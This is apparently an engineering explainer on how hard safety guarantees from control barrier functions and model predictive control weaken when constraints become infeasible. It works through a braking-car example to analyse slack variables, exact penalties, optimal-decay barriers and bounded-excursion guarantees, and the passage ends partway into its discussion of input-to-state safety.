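# How hard safety guarantees soften when constraints become infeasible

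## What a hard safety guarantee claims and how it becomes infeasible

In control engineering, a hard safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that an automatically controlled machine never leaves a set of states its designers consider safe. Engineers have applied such proofs to walking robots, cars and drones. One common tool is the control barrier function (CBF), and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes its implementation on a jet aircraft, the VISTA F-16. The proofs are especially attractive for learned controllers. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial, error and numerical reward, produces controllers that are hard to analyse, but a small component with a proven guarantee can sit between the learned controller and the motors and replace dangerous commands.

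All of these proofs assume that some safe command exists at every state the guarantee covers. A constraint is infeasible at a state where no allowed command can satisfy it. The software still has to send the motors something. How much of the original guarantee still holds depends on what it sends and what anyone can still prove about the result.

### States, inputs and the safe set

A car drives straight towards a wall. Its state x consists of its distance p to the wall in metres and its velocity v, which is negative while the car approaches. At each moment the controller chooses the input u, here the acceleration, within physical bounds called the input limits. This car can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Its motion follows ṗ = v and v̇ = u, where the dot means rate of change. The literature writes the general case as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f (the drift) describes how the state changes under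 zero input and g describes how the input affects that change.

The car must not pass the wall, so p ≥ 0 has to hold. That requirement does not yet mark out a set in which the car can stay. Suppose the car approaches at speed |v| and brakes at its limit u_max from now on. It stops after |v|/u_max seconds, its average speed on the way is |v|/2, and it therefore covers v²/(2u_max) metres. While it approaches, it can stay clear of the wall only if

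p ≥ v²/(2u_max).

At 3 m/s the car needs 9/10 = 0.9 m to stop. If only 0.5 m remains, no input can prevent a collision, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. Full braking reduces the squared speed from 9 to 9 − 2 × 5 × 0.5 = 4, so the car hits the wall at 2 m/s, 0.2 seconds later.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the same braking problem to distinguish two sets. The constraint set contains every state that meets the requirement now (p ≥ 0). A safe set contains only states from which the system can keep meeting it. Engineers usually describe a safe set by a function h that is non-negative exactly on that set. For the approaching car, h = p − v²/(2u_max); when the car stands still or moves away, h = p.

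A hard safety guarantee claims that a safe set is forward invariant, meaning that under a particular controller, a system that starts in the set stays in it for all later time. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, distinguish this from controlled invariance, which means only that some controller within the input limits could keep the system in the set.

### The barrier condition and the filter that enforces it

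A promise about all future time is hard to check directly. A control barrier function turns it into an inequality about the present moment. The function h is a CBF if, at every state of the safe set, some allowed input u achieves

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The usual choice is α(h) = γh with a constant gain γ. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly. At the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. With the linear choice, h can never drop below h(0)e^(−γt), a curve that approaches zero without crossing it.

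*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard theorem. If h is a CBF and its gradient does not vanish on the safe set's boundary, any Lipschitz continuous controller that always satisfies the inequality makes the safe set forward invariant.

For the car, ḣ = v(1 − u/u_max) while it approaches. Full braking makes this exactly zero, so a suitable input exists wherever h ≥ 0, and h is a genuine CBF. With γ = 2 per second and a speed of 3 m/s, the inequality becomes u ≥ 5 − (10/3)h:

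| Distance to wall | h | Least braking that satisfies the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.1 | none; the car may speed up by 2 m/s² |
| 2.4 m | 1.5 | 0 (coasting) |
| 1.4 m | 0.5 | 3.3 m/s² |
| 0.9 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | −0.4 | 6.3 m/s², more than the brakes can supply |

A safety filter applies this test to another controller's commands. Given a proposed input u_nom, it solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over allowed u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

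The constraint is linear in u and the cost is quadratic, so this is a quadratic program (QP), which a computer can solve in every control cycle. The filter passes a harmless command through unchanged. At 1.4 m from the wall, it would replace a command to coast with one to brake at 3.3 m/s². The proof holds whether u_nom comes from a human driver or a neural network.

### Two relatives: predictive control and shields

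Model predictive control (MPC) has the same aim but works by planning. At each step the computer uses a model to optimise a sequence of inputs over a short horizon, with constraints on every predicted state, then applies the first input and plans again from the next measurement. These constraints don't cover what happens after the horizon ends. For example, suppose the car has a horizon of 0.3 s and is 1 m from the wall, approaching at 3 m/s. Coasting takes it to 0.1 m, so every predicted position satisfies p ≥ 0 and the plan is admissible. But 0.1 s into that plan the car is at 0.7 m, too close to stop. The usual remedy is a terminal constraint, which forces the last predicted state into a set where the system can remain safe indefinitely. If the plan must end at a standstill, the horizon must also exceed the stopping time under maximum braking, as *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic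 Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) requires. For this car, that time is 0.6 s. The aim is recursive feasibility, which means that a problem solvable now stays solvable at every later step.

For systems with discrete states and actions, the counterpart of the filter is the shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield before learning starts, from a formal safety specification and a coarse finite model of the environment, or abstraction. They combine the two into a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the system picks the next action. The winning region consists of the game states from which the system can avoid every violation whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that are sure to keep the system in that region. One example is a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once open, has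 to stay open for three seconds while up to 2 litres a second flow in. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Every winning state has at least one action that leads to another winning state, so the shield always has an action it can allow, provided that the abstraction covers everything the real environment does.

### The assumption inside the theorem

Similarly, the barrier theorem applies only to functions that meet the barrier condition under the real input limits, at every state of the set that the designer claims. A reader can easily miss the importance of these limits, because Ames and colleagues write their basic QP with u unconstrained and deal with actuator limits in a separate section. Without limits, almost any function qualifies. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) observe in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*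 that h is then always a CBF as long as the input influences ḣ at every state.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that many safety claims in robotics are circular for this reason. In simplified form, the argument is that if some policy keeps the system in a set for all time, then the set is forward invariant under that policy. The conclusion repeats the assumption. In Kim's deliberately absurd example, the assumption makes a vehicle "safe" even though it is at the wall and moving into it at the speed of light. A paper that invokes the CBF theorem without checking that h is a CBF is circular in the same way.

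Kim therefore distinguishes between candidate and valid barrier functions. A candidate is a proposed function, often based on geometry, such as the distance to an obstacle. It becomes valid once someone has verified that every state in the claimed set has an allowed input that satisfies the condition. Until then, the QP may have no solution at some states, and the theorem does not apply.

The natural candidate for the car is h = p, and it fails at once, since ḣ = v does not contain u. A common repair applies the condition twice. Define ψ = ṗ + κp, require ψ̇ + κψ ≥ 0, and the result is

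u + 2κv + κ²p ≥ 0.

The inequality now includes u, but it still doesn't include the 5 m/s² limit. If the car is 1 m from the wall at 3 m/s and κ = 4, the inequality requires 8 m/s² of braking, so the QP is infeasible even though the car could still stop. If the car is 0.5 m from the wall at the same speed and κ = 12, the inequality reduces to u ≥ 0. The QP then has a solution and allows coasting, even though a crash is already certain.

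Whether the QP has a solution at one instant is therefore poor evidence, in either direction, of whether the system can be kept in the safe set. Lin and colleagues sort failures by source, calling infeasibility *intrinsic* when no controller could keep the system in the set and *representational* when a controller could but the chosen h or α describes the set badly. Tuning can fix representational failures but not intrinsic ones. In one of their examples, halving the gain on an otherwise sound function causes a representational failure, and restoring the gain fixes it. To show an intrinsic failure, they simulated a vehicle between two walls with the double condition above and raised κ from 4 to 8 when the QP first lost feasibility. Feasibility returned briefly, but the vehicle still left the corridor, as it also did under full braking from the start. Only a smaller safe set that accounted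 for braking distance fixed the problem.

High gains let a vehicle approach the boundary faster, and in Kim's simulations of vehicles with inertia they led to collisions. Kim also warns against relying on the many demonstrations that model the robot as if the controller set its velocity directly. In that model, standing still is always a safe input among fixed obstacles, so even a naive constraint succeeds. That success is not evidence that the constraint would work for a car that needs 0.9 m to stop.

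### How safe inputs run out

Input limits are the simplest cause of infeasibility, and they alone explain the wall example. Most other causes use up the margin that input limits leave.

Disturbances and model error can directly make a safety guarantee infeasible. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 5. The stopping distance from 3 m/s grows from 0.9 m to 1.5 m, and a car 1 m from the wall, that the model places inside the safe set, hits it at about 1.7 m/s. Designers can add margins against such errors, but margins also use up braking power. In *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026), the safety margins are largest at the start, when least is known about the system, and they increase the control effort the QP requires.

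Constraints can also conflict. Suppose a second car follows so closely that the first must not brake harder than 3 m/s². At 1.4 m from the wall, the first car must brake at 3.3 m/s² or more to stay safe from the wall (see the table above), so it can satisfy either constraint alone but not both. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) points out, for quadratic barriers, that checking barriers one at a time cannot reveal such conflicts.

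Other agents change the safe set as they move. If the wall is replaced by a vehicle approaching at 1 m/s, the closing speed is 4 m/s, and the car needs 1.6 m and must finish by reversing. Kim describes an obstacle's motion as a virtual drift that the controller cannot influence, so any guarantee depends on an assumed bound on the obstacle's speed. Derajić notes that planning for the worst case within such bounds can leave a robot in a dense crowd with no admissible way forward.

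The theorem also assumes that the controller reacts continuously, while a computer holds each input until its next cycle. For the car's valid barrier with a high gain, γ = 20 per second, the condition allows braking at only 1.7 m/s² when the car is 1 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s. This is safe in continuous time because the required braking rises smoothly as the car advances. But if the computer holds that value for 0.1 s, the car ends up 0.71 m from the wall at 2.83 m/s and needs 0.80 m to stop.

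The last cause is the solver, which may return its answer late or fail to return one. Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, point out that the guarantees of both MPC and barrier-based QPs assume an exact solution at every sampling time, and that a late answer leaves the system running without feedback. Capping the number of iterations bounds the delay but not the error in the answer. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports a median solve time of 28 milliseconds and a maximum of 5.74 seconds over 28,131 solves. In 163 of them, or 0.58%, the solver failed or missed its tolerance and the vehicle braked gently instead. Approximation can also cause a failure. The vehicle filter in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) linearises a harder problem, and the linearised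 version can be infeasible when the original is feasible.

### Three responses

An implementer who expects the quadratic program (QP) to become infeasible at times can relax the constraint by adding a slack variable. The optimiser can then violate the barrier condition by some amount, subject to a penalty, so the QP always has a solution. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) states that the resulting inputs are no longer guaranteed to be safe.

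The implementer can instead switch to another controller when the main computation returns no result. The robot arm in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) holds its last reference position if no checked command is ready within the cycle. The planner in *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) can use the rest of its previous plan. Some fallbacks have their own proof, such as the one in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, while others are emergency stops that engineers apply without a proof.

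The remaining course is to prove in advance that neither measure will ever be necessary. This usually means claiming less. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) notes that there may be no controller that can keep a vehicle inside an arbitrary constraint set, so it constructs a smaller set for which one exists within the input limits. Lin and colleagues measure how tight such a set is by the share of full actuator capability that the system needs at the worst point of the boundary. Any value up to 1 means that some controller can keep the system inside the set. For the car, the set p ≥ 0 scores infinity, because no brake can stop the car instantly at the wall. The set with the braking distance built in scores exactly 1, which leaves no margin for a wet road. Designing for brakes of 4 m/s² instead of 5 lowers the score to 0.8, but the car must then stay at least 1.125 m from the wall at 3 m/s.

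## Slack variables: how a controller is allowed to break its constraint

Slack variables came to safety filters from process control, where engineers use MPC to run reactors and similar plants. These plants need an input in every cycle, but a controller with hard constraints has none to send when its MPC problem has no solution. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, by Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025), explains that the plant then needs an auxiliary controller. The paper concerns programmable logic controllers, the sturdy, low-powered computers common in factories. Gracia and colleagues expect infeasibility when a linear model steers a nonlinear plant, because of disturbances, model error and errors in the estimated state. Their design therefore lets the optimiser violate almost every limit, but penalises the violations.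 Only the limit on the next input stays hard, because an actuator cannot exceed its physical range. They prove that the softened problem has a solution for every estimated state and disturbance, provided that the planning horizon exceeds a number of steps that depends on the model.

A cruder remedy is to drop the constraints for part of the horizon until the problem becomes solvable. Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, object that this can cause large violations whose size the designer cannot tune. With a slack variable, the designer can tune it through the penalty on violations. They classify actuator limits and critical bounds on safe operation as hard, while limits that express a desired specification can be soft because the plant may tolerate a short violation. By this division, a safety filter with slack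 on its barrier condition softens a bound that should be hard.

*On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* gives a reason for softening besides infeasibility, which is that hard performance limits can themselves cause stability problems. It adds that engineers usually find the right degree of softening by trial and error. Paulson, Buehler and colleagues (2015), in *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints*, had to soften constraints because they control a fermentation process under random disturbances that have no upper bound. Bounded inputs can't keep such a system in a bounded set forever, so any hard constraint that confines its state will fail at some point.

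### What a violation costs

Consider a controller that should use as little input as possible but must apply at least 1 unit. The hard problem is to minimise u² subject to u ≥ 1, and the answer is u = 1. With a slack variable s, it becomes

minimise u² + penalty(s), subject to u ≥ 1 − s and s ≥ 0.

The optimiser never applies more than it must, so u = 1 − s. Suppose the penalty is quadratic, λs² with some weight λ. The total cost is then (1 − s)² + λs², which is lowest at

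s = 1/(1 + λ).

A weight of 9 leaves a slack of 0.1, and a weight of 99 leaves 0.01. No finite weight brings the slack to zero, even though the controller could choose u = 1, which needs no slack.

With a linear penalty ρs, called an L1 penalty, the cost (1 − s)² + ρs is lowest at s = 1 − ρ/2 when ρ is below 2. When ρ is 2 or more, the cost is lowest at s = 0, so the optimiser meets the constraint exactly.

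Quadratic and linear penalties differ in how they treat the first small amount of slack. Starting from u = 1, a little slack lowers the cost by about 2 per unit of slack. A quadratic penalty is flat at zero, so the first bit of slack adds almost no penalty and always lowers the total. A linear penalty grows at the full rate ρ from the start, so slack stops lowering the total once ρ reaches 2. This threshold is the Lagrange multiplier of the hard problem, the rate at which the best achievable cost falls as the constraint loosens. A penalty is exact if it keeps the slack at zero whenever the hard constraint can be met.

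Suppose next that the actuator can deliver no more than 0.6. No penalty can now push the slack below 0.4.

| Penalty | Slack without the cap | Slack with the cap | Avoidable part with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Quadratic, λ = 9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Quadratic, λ = 99 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Linear, ρ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Linear, ρ = 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

With λ = 1 the slack is 0.5 in both cases, but 0.4 of it is necessary with the cap and none of it is necessary without the cap. A log of slack values would not distinguish the two cases. To do that, an engineer has to solve a second problem that minimises s alone under the same input limits. The minimum is the necessary slack, and the controller used any slack beyond that because it lowered the total objective. With an exact penalty, any positive slack proves that no allowed input would have met the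 constraint.

The same arithmetic governs a barrier filter. Let d be the amount by which the proposed input misses the barrier condition, and let b be the change in ḣ per unit of input. If the filter has one barrier, a quadratic penalty λs² and no active input limit, the slack is

s = d/(1 + λ‖b‖²).

The slack is positive whenever the filter corrects anything. In the braking example, the car is coasting at 3 m/s with 1.4 m to the wall, and the hard filter brakes at 3.3 m/s². Here d = 2 and b = 0.6. With λ = 10, the slack is 0.43 and the filter brakes at only 2.6 m/s², although the brakes could supply 5 m/s². With λ = 100, it brakes at 3.2 m/s².

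By the formula above, a quadratic penalty relaxes the safety constraint whenever the filter has to change the reference input, which descriptions of slack in the literature often miss. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns a barrier function from recorded data, uses this penalty but describes the slack as relaxing the constraint when strictly necessary. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the same kind of program but describes the tradeoff more openly. Small penalty weights favor performance and large ones favor caution, and a supervisor uses the slack to balance the two. The slack is hard to interpret as a signal because it rises both when the brakes are insufficient and when they are sufficient but the objective penalizes braking heavily.

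A controller can avoid needless slack by first trying to solve the QP with hard constraints. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) deals with uncrewed boats that may start too close together or be pushed together by wind and currents that their model omits. Its filter adds slack only to the constraints that make the QP infeasible. Slack therefore stays at zero whenever the hard-constrained QP has a solution, whatever the penalty weight. When there is no solution, the weight still affects how much slack is used. The small problem above, with the cap in place and λ = 1, used 0.1 more than it needed.

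### How heavy an exact penalty must be

Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013), in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*, state the general condition, which they take from convex programming. The hard problem is to minimise f(z) subject to constraints g₁(z) ≤ 0, …, g_r(z) ≤ 0. The soft version is

minimise f(z) + σ₁(δ₁ + … + δ_r) + σ₂(δ₁² + … + δ_r²), subject to g_j(z) ≤ δ_j and δ_j ≥ 0.

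All the functions must be convex, an optimal solution must exist, and the hard problem must have Lagrange multipliers μ₁, …, μ_r for which strong duality holds. A convex QP with a solution meets the duality requirement automatically. If σ₁ is at least as large as the largest multiplier, the hard and softened problems have the same optimal cost. If it is strictly larger, they also have the same solutions. The quadratic weight σ₂ does not affect whether the penalty is exact and may be zero, but Jerez and colleagues keep it positive because their numerical analysis requires it.

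*Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) treats such penalties for MPC, and Gracia and colleagues cite it for the existence of a sufficient weight. Finding that weight is harder because a controller solves a different problem at every state, with different multipliers, and the weight has to exceed the largest multiplier across all states. Jerez and colleagues note that designers generally don't know this number in advance and treat the weight as a tuning parameter.

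Paulson and colleagues write the bound as an optimisation problem that maximises the largest multiplier over all states at which the hard problem is feasible. This problem is difficult to solve because an explicit description of those states is not always available, and the conditions that define the multipliers (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions) are nonconvex, so a solver may miss the true maximum. They mention that the designer can instead either simplify the controller to a QP, for which a finite number of linear programs gives a conservative bound, or choose the largest weight that doesn't cause numerical problems. The second method is easy to apply, but it does not establish that the weight is large enough.

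In the braking example, no finite weight ρ is large enough to keep the slack at zero at every speed. If the driver keeps proposing to coast and the car is on the boundary of its safe set, where only full braking keeps it safe, the multiplier is 50/|v|. It is 16.7 at 3 m/s and 100 at 0.5 m/s, and it grows without limit as the car slows down, because braking a slow car hardly changes its stopping distance. With ρ = 100, six times the multiplier at 3 m/s, a car that starts 0.9 m from the wall at that speed brakes fully until it reaches 0.5 m/s, 2.5 cm from the wall. Below that speed, the multiplier exceeds ρ, so the filter allows slack and eases off the brakes as the car slows. The car touches the wall at 0.25 m/s, whereas the hard filter would have stopped it exactly at the wall. Raising ρ to 1,000 reduces the impact speed to 0.025 m/s, which is negligible in practice, but the theorem no longer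 holds for either value.

Making the weight very large also causes problems. Paulson and colleagues point out that above some value, the optimiser can no longer numerically resolve changes in the original cost. Gracia and colleagues warn that a large weight can increase the number of solver iterations when the hard problem is infeasible, which is when a quick answer matters most. They add that a small weight can cause violations even when the hard problem has a solution. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) reports that with the quadratic penalties common in soft-constrained MPC, a large penalty can weaken the stability guarantee, because it inflates the cost function used in the stability proof but not the guaranteed decrease in that cost at each step.

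Exactness also applies to each optimisation separately. It ensures that the soft controller picks the same input as the hard one whenever the hard one has a solution, but it doesn't keep the system in states where a solution exists. If the hard controller would eventually reach an infeasible state, so will the soft one, and from then on it will need slack however large the penalty is.

For MPC, Zeilinger and colleagues report that exact penalties preserve stability inside the feasible set of the hard problem. Softening the terminal constraint as well makes the problem solvable from far more states, but it breaks the usual stability proof. That proof extends the previous plan with a control law known to work near the target, and uses this to show that the optimal cost falls at each step. If the plan may end anywhere, it can end where this control law would exceed the input limits. Even where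 the law respects those limits, the slack penalties can outweigh the decrease in cost. Zeilinger and colleagues restore stability by requiring the plan to end in a larger terminal set on which the input limits still hold. The system is then proven to settle, but it may violate its state constraints on the way.

### Which inequality carries the slack

In papers on barrier-based controllers, "slack" can mean any of three things, with very different consequences for safety. In the table, the function V measures the distance from the goal, and c is a positive constant.

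| Where the relaxation sits | Condition | What remains at h = 0 | Solvable under input limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability condition | V̇ ≤ −cV + δ, with ḣ ≥ −α(h) unchanged | ḣ ≥ 0 | not always |
| Decay rate | ḣ ≥ −ωα(h) | ḣ ≥ 0 | wherever h > 0 |
| Safety inequality | ḣ ≥ −α(h) − s | ḣ ≥ −s | always |

The set can remain forward invariant only if h does not decrease at the boundary, where h = 0. The h = 0 column shows that only the last form allows a decrease there. It is also the only form that always has a solution.

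### Slack on the stability condition

Many controllers have a goal, such as reaching a position or holding a speed, as well as a safety requirement. Engineers express the goal with a control Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. As long as V̇ ≤ −cV, the system approaches its target. *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard optimization program that combines both aims. The program adds a slack variable δ, with a quadratic penalty, to the Lyapunov condition and leaves the barrier condition hard.

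Their example is a cruise control. The driver wants 30 m/s, but the vehicle ahead is doing 16 m/s. The goal function is V = (v − 30)², and the barrier h = gap − 1.8v keeps the gap above 1.8 seconds' worth of travel. Once the car has settled behind the other vehicle at 16 m/s, V stays at 196, while the stability condition with c = 1 requires it to fall at 196 per second. The slack is therefore at least 196 for as long as the car follows at that speed. The car is still safe, and a large, permanent slack of this kind means only that it is travelling more slowly than the driver wanted.

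This slack resolves conflicts between the goal and safety. It doesn't help when the barrier condition conflicts with the input limits, because both remain hard. In the simulations, the car can brake at no more than a quarter of gravity, about 2.5 m/s², and starts 100 m behind the other vehicle. The program stays solvable from initial speeds of 26 and 28 m/s but becomes infeasible partway through the runs that start at 30 and 32 m/s. According to *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, most methods of this type secure feasibility with slack on either the Lyapunov condition alone or both the Lyapunov and barrier conditions. A method that uses slack therefore may or may not relax the safety condition.

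### A decay rate that the optimiser chooses

Zeng and colleagues propose a different relaxation for the infeasible runs. Their optimal-decay version of the barrier condition makes the rate at which h may fall a decision variable:

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² + p_ω(ω − ω₀)² over allowed u and ω, subject to ḣ ≥ −ωα(h).

Here ω₀ is the preferred rate, usually 1, and p_ω sets the penalty for departing from it. When h > 0, a large enough ω makes any given input satisfy the constraint, so the program has a solution at every such state as long as the set of allowed inputs is convex.

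A change of variables relates this to ordinary slack. With ω₀ = 1 and s = (ω − 1)α(h), the condition becomes ḣ ≥ −α(h) − s, and the penalty becomes p_ω s²/α(h)². An optimal-decay filter is therefore a filter with quadratic slack whose weight grows without limit as h approaches zero. Deep inside the safe set, the penalty for relaxing the constraint is small, and a faster approach to the boundary does no harm by itself. At the boundary, the constraint cannot be relaxed and becomes ḣ ≥ 0. *Optimal Decay Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Gessow, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as Nagumo's condition, which any controller that keeps the system in the set must satisfy.

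Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions*, turn this into a theorem. They call h an optimal-decay CBF if every state of the safe set has an input u and a number ω ≥ 0 for which

ḣ + ωα(h) > 0.

Any locally Lipschitz controller that satisfies ḣ ≥ −ωα(h), where ω ≥ 0 can vary from state to state, makes the safe set forward invariant. This is because the ω term vanishes at h = 0, so the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0 and h cannot fall. Checking h also becomes easier. If the inputs have no limits, only the boundary points where the input does not affect ḣ need checking, and at those points h must increase regardless of the input.

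In one of their examples, a fixed rate makes the filter fail even though the system could easily stay safe. A point mass moves along a line and must stay between −1 and 1. Its input is its acceleration, which is unlimited. Applying the barrier condition twice, as for the car, gives h = −2xẋ + 2(1 − x²). At the midpoint, x = 0, h always equals 2, and its rate of change is −2ẋ² whatever the input. A fixed rule α(h) = 2h lets h fall by at most 4 per second there. If the mass crosses the midpoint at a speed of 1.5, h falls at 4.5 per second and the filter has no solution, although the mass could still stop well before the edge. Raising the gain only raises the speed at which this happens. The optimal-decay filter sets ω to 1.125, which permits the 4.5 per second and restores a solution. In Lin and colleagues' terms, this failure is representational because the choice of α caused it, and a variable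 ω is a sound way to fix it.

*Safe Receding-Horizon Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Using Constrained Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2026) obtains the same effect by multiplying the slack by h. Its constraint always has a solution away from the boundary. On the boundary, it has one if the controls can influence h at every point, which the paper assumes. The feasibility result also assumes that the three control variables can take any real value.

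Sometimes the quantity to keep positive is a matrix, as when a robot arm must stay away from configurations in which it can't move in some direction. Gessow and colleagues show that a single ω can then reject inputs that would leave the safety margin unchanged at the boundary. They replace it with a matrix of multipliers, which accepts exactly the inputs that don't reduce the margin there. Forward invariance still depends on every boundary point having some input that strictly increases the margin.

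### Solvable at every point, and still unsafe

Optimal decay doesn't guarantee that last requirement. The guarantee of Zeng and colleagues covers each state with h > 0 separately, and they say that it doesn't keep the system safe. The braking example with the naive choice h = p shows that the program can be feasible without preventing a collision. Since ḣ = v, the input does not appear in the condition, so only ω can be adjusted to satisfy it. With α(h) = 2h, a car that approaches at 3 m/s needs ω = 1.5 at a distance of 1 m, 3 at 0.5 m, 15 at 0.1 m and 150 at 1 cm. Each of these programs has a unique solution, and in each the filter passes the driver's command through unchanged, so a coasting car hits the wall at its full 3 m/s. The program first becomes infeasible at p = 0, when the car has already reached the wall.

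Ong and colleagues' definition rules this candidate out because at p = 0 the input has no influence on ḣ and h is falling. But the definition assumes unlimited inputs, so it still allows some bad candidates. The car's other candidate, ψ = ṗ + κp, passes because braking always affects ψ̇ and unlimited brakes could always hold ψ at zero. Holding it there takes κ|v| of braking, which real brakes of 5 m/s² can supply only up to 1.25 m/s when κ = 4. At higher speeds on the boundary, no allowed input keeps ψ from falling, whatever the value of ω.

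The cruise control shows the same gap in simulation. With p_ω = 10⁸, the optimal-decay controller departs from ω = 1 only where the fixed-rate program has no solution, and it remains safe from all the initial speeds that Zeng and colleagues plot. With p_ω = 100 and an initial speed of 32 m/s, it becomes unsafe after about four seconds. Both controllers have the same barrier, brakes and theorem, but the smaller penalty on changing ω lets the car use up its distance early. On the boundary h = 0, full braking and air resistance can keep h from falling only if the car is traveling below about 20.6 m/s, and the car with p_ω = 100 reaches the boundary faster than that.

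A designer who uses optimal decay therefore no longer has to find a suitable α, but still has to find a suitable set. With input limits, the designer has to check that every point with h = 0 has an allowed input that gives ḣ ≥ 0.

### Slack on the safety inequality

When the slack variable s is added directly to the barrier condition, a large enough s makes any input acceptable at any state, including states on the boundary. The proof of forward invariance fails because it relies on the condition to restrict inputs at the boundary.

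Adding slack seems at first to have no downside. When the hard condition is infeasible, the theorem gives no guarantee anyway, and an input that comes as close as possible to satisfying the condition is probably better than none. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* defends slack this way, arguing that a high penalty makes a boat that is too close to another take aggressive action to get away.

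A slack variable can break the guarantee even at states where the hard condition is feasible. Suppose the car is exactly on the boundary of its safe set, 0.9 m from the wall at 3 m/s, and the driver wants to coast. A quadratic penalty with λ = 100 gives a slack of 0.08, and the filter brakes at 4.9 m/s² instead of 5. The car leaves the safe set at once, and after that no input can prevent it from touching the wall. The barrier function was valid and the brakes were sufficient, so the hard filter would have kept the car safe. The slack alone broke the guarantee, because braking 0.1 m/s² harder would have added more to the objective than the violation did.

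An exact penalty avoids this, but only under conditions that make the slack redundant. If the designer has proved that the hard condition is feasible throughout the safe set and that the penalty weight exceeds every multiplier there, the slack stays at zero and the original theorem applies unchanged. The slack is then needed only for events outside the model, such as a wet road. Without both proofs, the designer cannot say in advance at which states the theorem applies.

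*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead states openly when its safety guarantee holds. It uses barriers on an approximate linear model to filter a learned controller's actions, and tightens each barrier by a margin for the model's error. The filter includes heavily penalised slack to prevent numerical failure. The paper says that a step with positive slack does not enforce the strict certificate, and it limits its theoretical safety claims to runs in which the slack is zero or stays below an explicit bound.

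## What is still guaranteed after a constraint is relaxed

A relaxed barrier condition can still support a proof if the slack has a known upper limit. The proof then shows that the system stays within a larger set than the original one. The size of that set depends on the slack limit and on how strongly the condition pulls the system back.

### From a limit on slack to a limit on the excursion

The argument is simplest in discrete time, where the barrier condition lets h lose at most a fraction η of its value per step. With slack ε, the condition becomes

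h(next) ≥ (1 − η)h(now) − ε.

Suppose that the slack never exceeds a fixed number ε. Adding ε/η to both sides gives

h(next) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η)h(now) − ε + ε/η.

The last two terms add up to (1 − η)ε/η, so

h(next) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η)(h(now) + ε/η).

The relaxed condition on h is equivalent to the original condition, without slack, on the function h + ε/η. If that function is non-negative now, it stays non-negative at every later step. The larger set h ≥ −ε/η is therefore forward invariant.

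With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the permitted excursion ε/η is 0.5. For a pendulum that must not lean more than 1 radian from upright, h = 1 − θ for a lean to one side. The relaxed guarantee allows it to reach 1.5 radians, or 86 degrees, which is almost horizontal. The excursion is ten times the slack because slack can recur at every step. Starting from the edge of the safe set, h can fall to −0.05 after one step, −0.095 after two and −0.33 after ten. It never falls below −0.5, because outside the safe set the condition requires h to recover a tenth of its magnitude per step. At h = −0.5 that recovery is 0.05, which cancels the slack.

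For the same slack, η = 1 would limit the excursion to 0.05 radians, while η = 0.01 would allow 5 radians, too large a bound to restrict a pendulum. However, a higher η requires a faster return from outside the safe set, so the slack may grow.

### Continuous time and input-to-state safety

In continuous time, suppose ḣ ≥ −γh − s and the slack s never exceeds s_max. When h = −s_max/γ, the term −γh equals s_max, which is at least as large as the slack, so ḣ ≥ 0 and h cannot fall further. The set h ≥ −s_max/γ is therefore forward invariant.

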